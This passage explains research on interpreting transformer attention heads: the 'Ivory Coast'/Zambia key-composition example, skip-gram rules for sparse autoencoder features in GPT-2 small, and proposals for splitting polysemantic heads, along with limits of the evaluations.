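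When the researchers returned to ordinary text, they found that this pattern explains only part of the head's behaviour. Some of the strongest examples contain no places. In others, all the places belong to the same region and none stands out. For many, the researchers could not easily tell whether the pattern fits. The 98% result is reliable for the one type of sentence they chose.

### "Ivory" and the Zambian feature

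In one of the examples that seemed not to fit, 87% of the head's attention from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" goes to "a" in "we've had a real laugh", which looks like noise on an attention map.

QK attribution showed that the most important pair of features was one for Ivory Coast at "Ivory" and one for Zambia at "a". The text is about a trip to Zambia and has already mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian charity. Luger and colleagues searched for a head that attends from "a" to "chikumbuso" and found one in an earlier layer that writes exactly these Zambian features at "a". The later head then reads them in its keys. This is key composition, which also links a previous-token head to an induction head.

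The head therefore connects a country with something from a different country, but the second country is present only as a feature that an earlier head stored at an unrelated word. For a similar reason, the word "was" could replace "waste" in Jain and Wallace's classifiers.

To test the explanation, Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with other names. With "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08, and with "Lusaka", the Zambian capital, it fell to 0.10. With the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27. This supports the idea that the head attends less to matches within one country. But the median is less than a third of the value for "Ivory Coast", so something else about "Ivory" must matter too. The test also changed only the query side. Removing the Zambian feature from "a" would test the link to the earlier head more directly.

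### Rules instead of examples

Researchers found both the cut-off at 1986 and the foreign cities by changing the input systematically. Neither was apparent from the texts on which the heads were most active. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) try to use a head's weights to produce descriptions that make a prediction for any text.

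Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of each head of GPT-2 small and looked for rules that predict when the autoencoder's features are active. The simplest are skip-gram rules. One such rule predicts that a feature in the first layer is active when the current token is "then" and "If" occurred earlier. To find these rules, the researchers looked for pairs of query and key features that the head matches, where the head's value matrix also turns the key feature into the output feature.

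About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe a majority of the features fairly well, although the rules fitted worse in later layers. Some features also needed rules about what is absent. One is active at "com" after "://", as in a web address, unless "twitter" occurred earlier. The word "twitter" draws attention away from "://" and lowers the feature's activity. The feature's strongest examples would all be web addresses, and nobody reading them would notice that Twitter's was missing. To confirm that such words lower activity, Friedman and colleagues added up to four copies of them to texts on which the features were active, and the activity fell with each copy. Other features track how often a word has occurred, such as one that becomes more active with each occurrence of "games".

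Their evaluation makes the rules look better than they would on ordinary text. For each feature, they compared the 100 passages on which it was most active with 100 on which it was inactive, and left out everything in between. If a rule detected 90% of the active cases and wrongly accepted 5% of the inactive ones, about 95% of its positive predictions would be right in a balanced test, but only about 2% would be right on text where the feature is active on one token in a thousand.

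If a role is a short description, a hundred rules for each of a head's many features do not amount to one either. But a particular sentence can show that the rules are wrong, whereas it could hardly contradict a description as vague as "retrieves relevant content". Friedman and colleagues also assume that a head copies the feature that attracts its attention. This would fail for the rhyme head, which attends to a line break because of the sound before it but copies only the line break.

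### Splitting a head

Luger and colleagues propose a more direct test for polysemantic heads. Researchers would look for the weights of three new heads, one for each behaviour of the line-width head, and check whether the three together reproduce the original head's output. Nobody has reported doing this yet.

Each new head would have to carry out its own behaviour and write nothing the rest of the time, perhaps by attending to the start token. Matching the original head's output would not be enough, since a copy of that head and two heads that write nothing would also match it. Success would not prove that there are exactly three behaviours, because one could probably also split the year behaviour into a head for years before 1500 and a head for later ones. The test would be more convincing if the answer selection head, which Luger and colleagues believe has one role, turned out to be much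 harder to split.

If that head does have one role, its queries and keys may use many dimensions at once, and researchers have little experience describing such objects. Luger and colleagues say that many behaviours may need only two to six dimensions, while others may need nearly all that a head has. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) looks for small parts of a head's query and key space that people can interpret, which would help with behaviours that need few dimensions.

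Splitting also assumes that each behaviour belongs to one head. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) instead start from the weights of a whole layer. They write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices and train these so that only a few matter for any given text. The model must give nearly the same output when any combination of the others is removed, including combinations chosen to change the output most. In a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, the pieces of the attention layers usually spanned several heads. For example, one query piece and one key piece together detect "it" followed by a form of "to be". A month later, Luger and colleagues suspected that large models also spread some behaviours over several heads, but had no confirmed example.

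Four heads are a small sample, and Luger and colleagues picked the line-width head partly because its behaviours were easy to separate. They also studied one pair of tokens at a time, which would miss a rule such as "attend to a name if there is one, and otherwise to the last verb". A head can follow that rule by giving names higher scores than verbs. Heads that attend over long distances have received even less study.

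Other researchers can now use the tool to examine more than 36,000 heads in 37 models on the website Neuronpedia, as Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*. However, Anthropic's open-source version doesn't let users type in new sentences or rank all heads by their attention between two chosen words, and both functions were essential for examining the fourth head.
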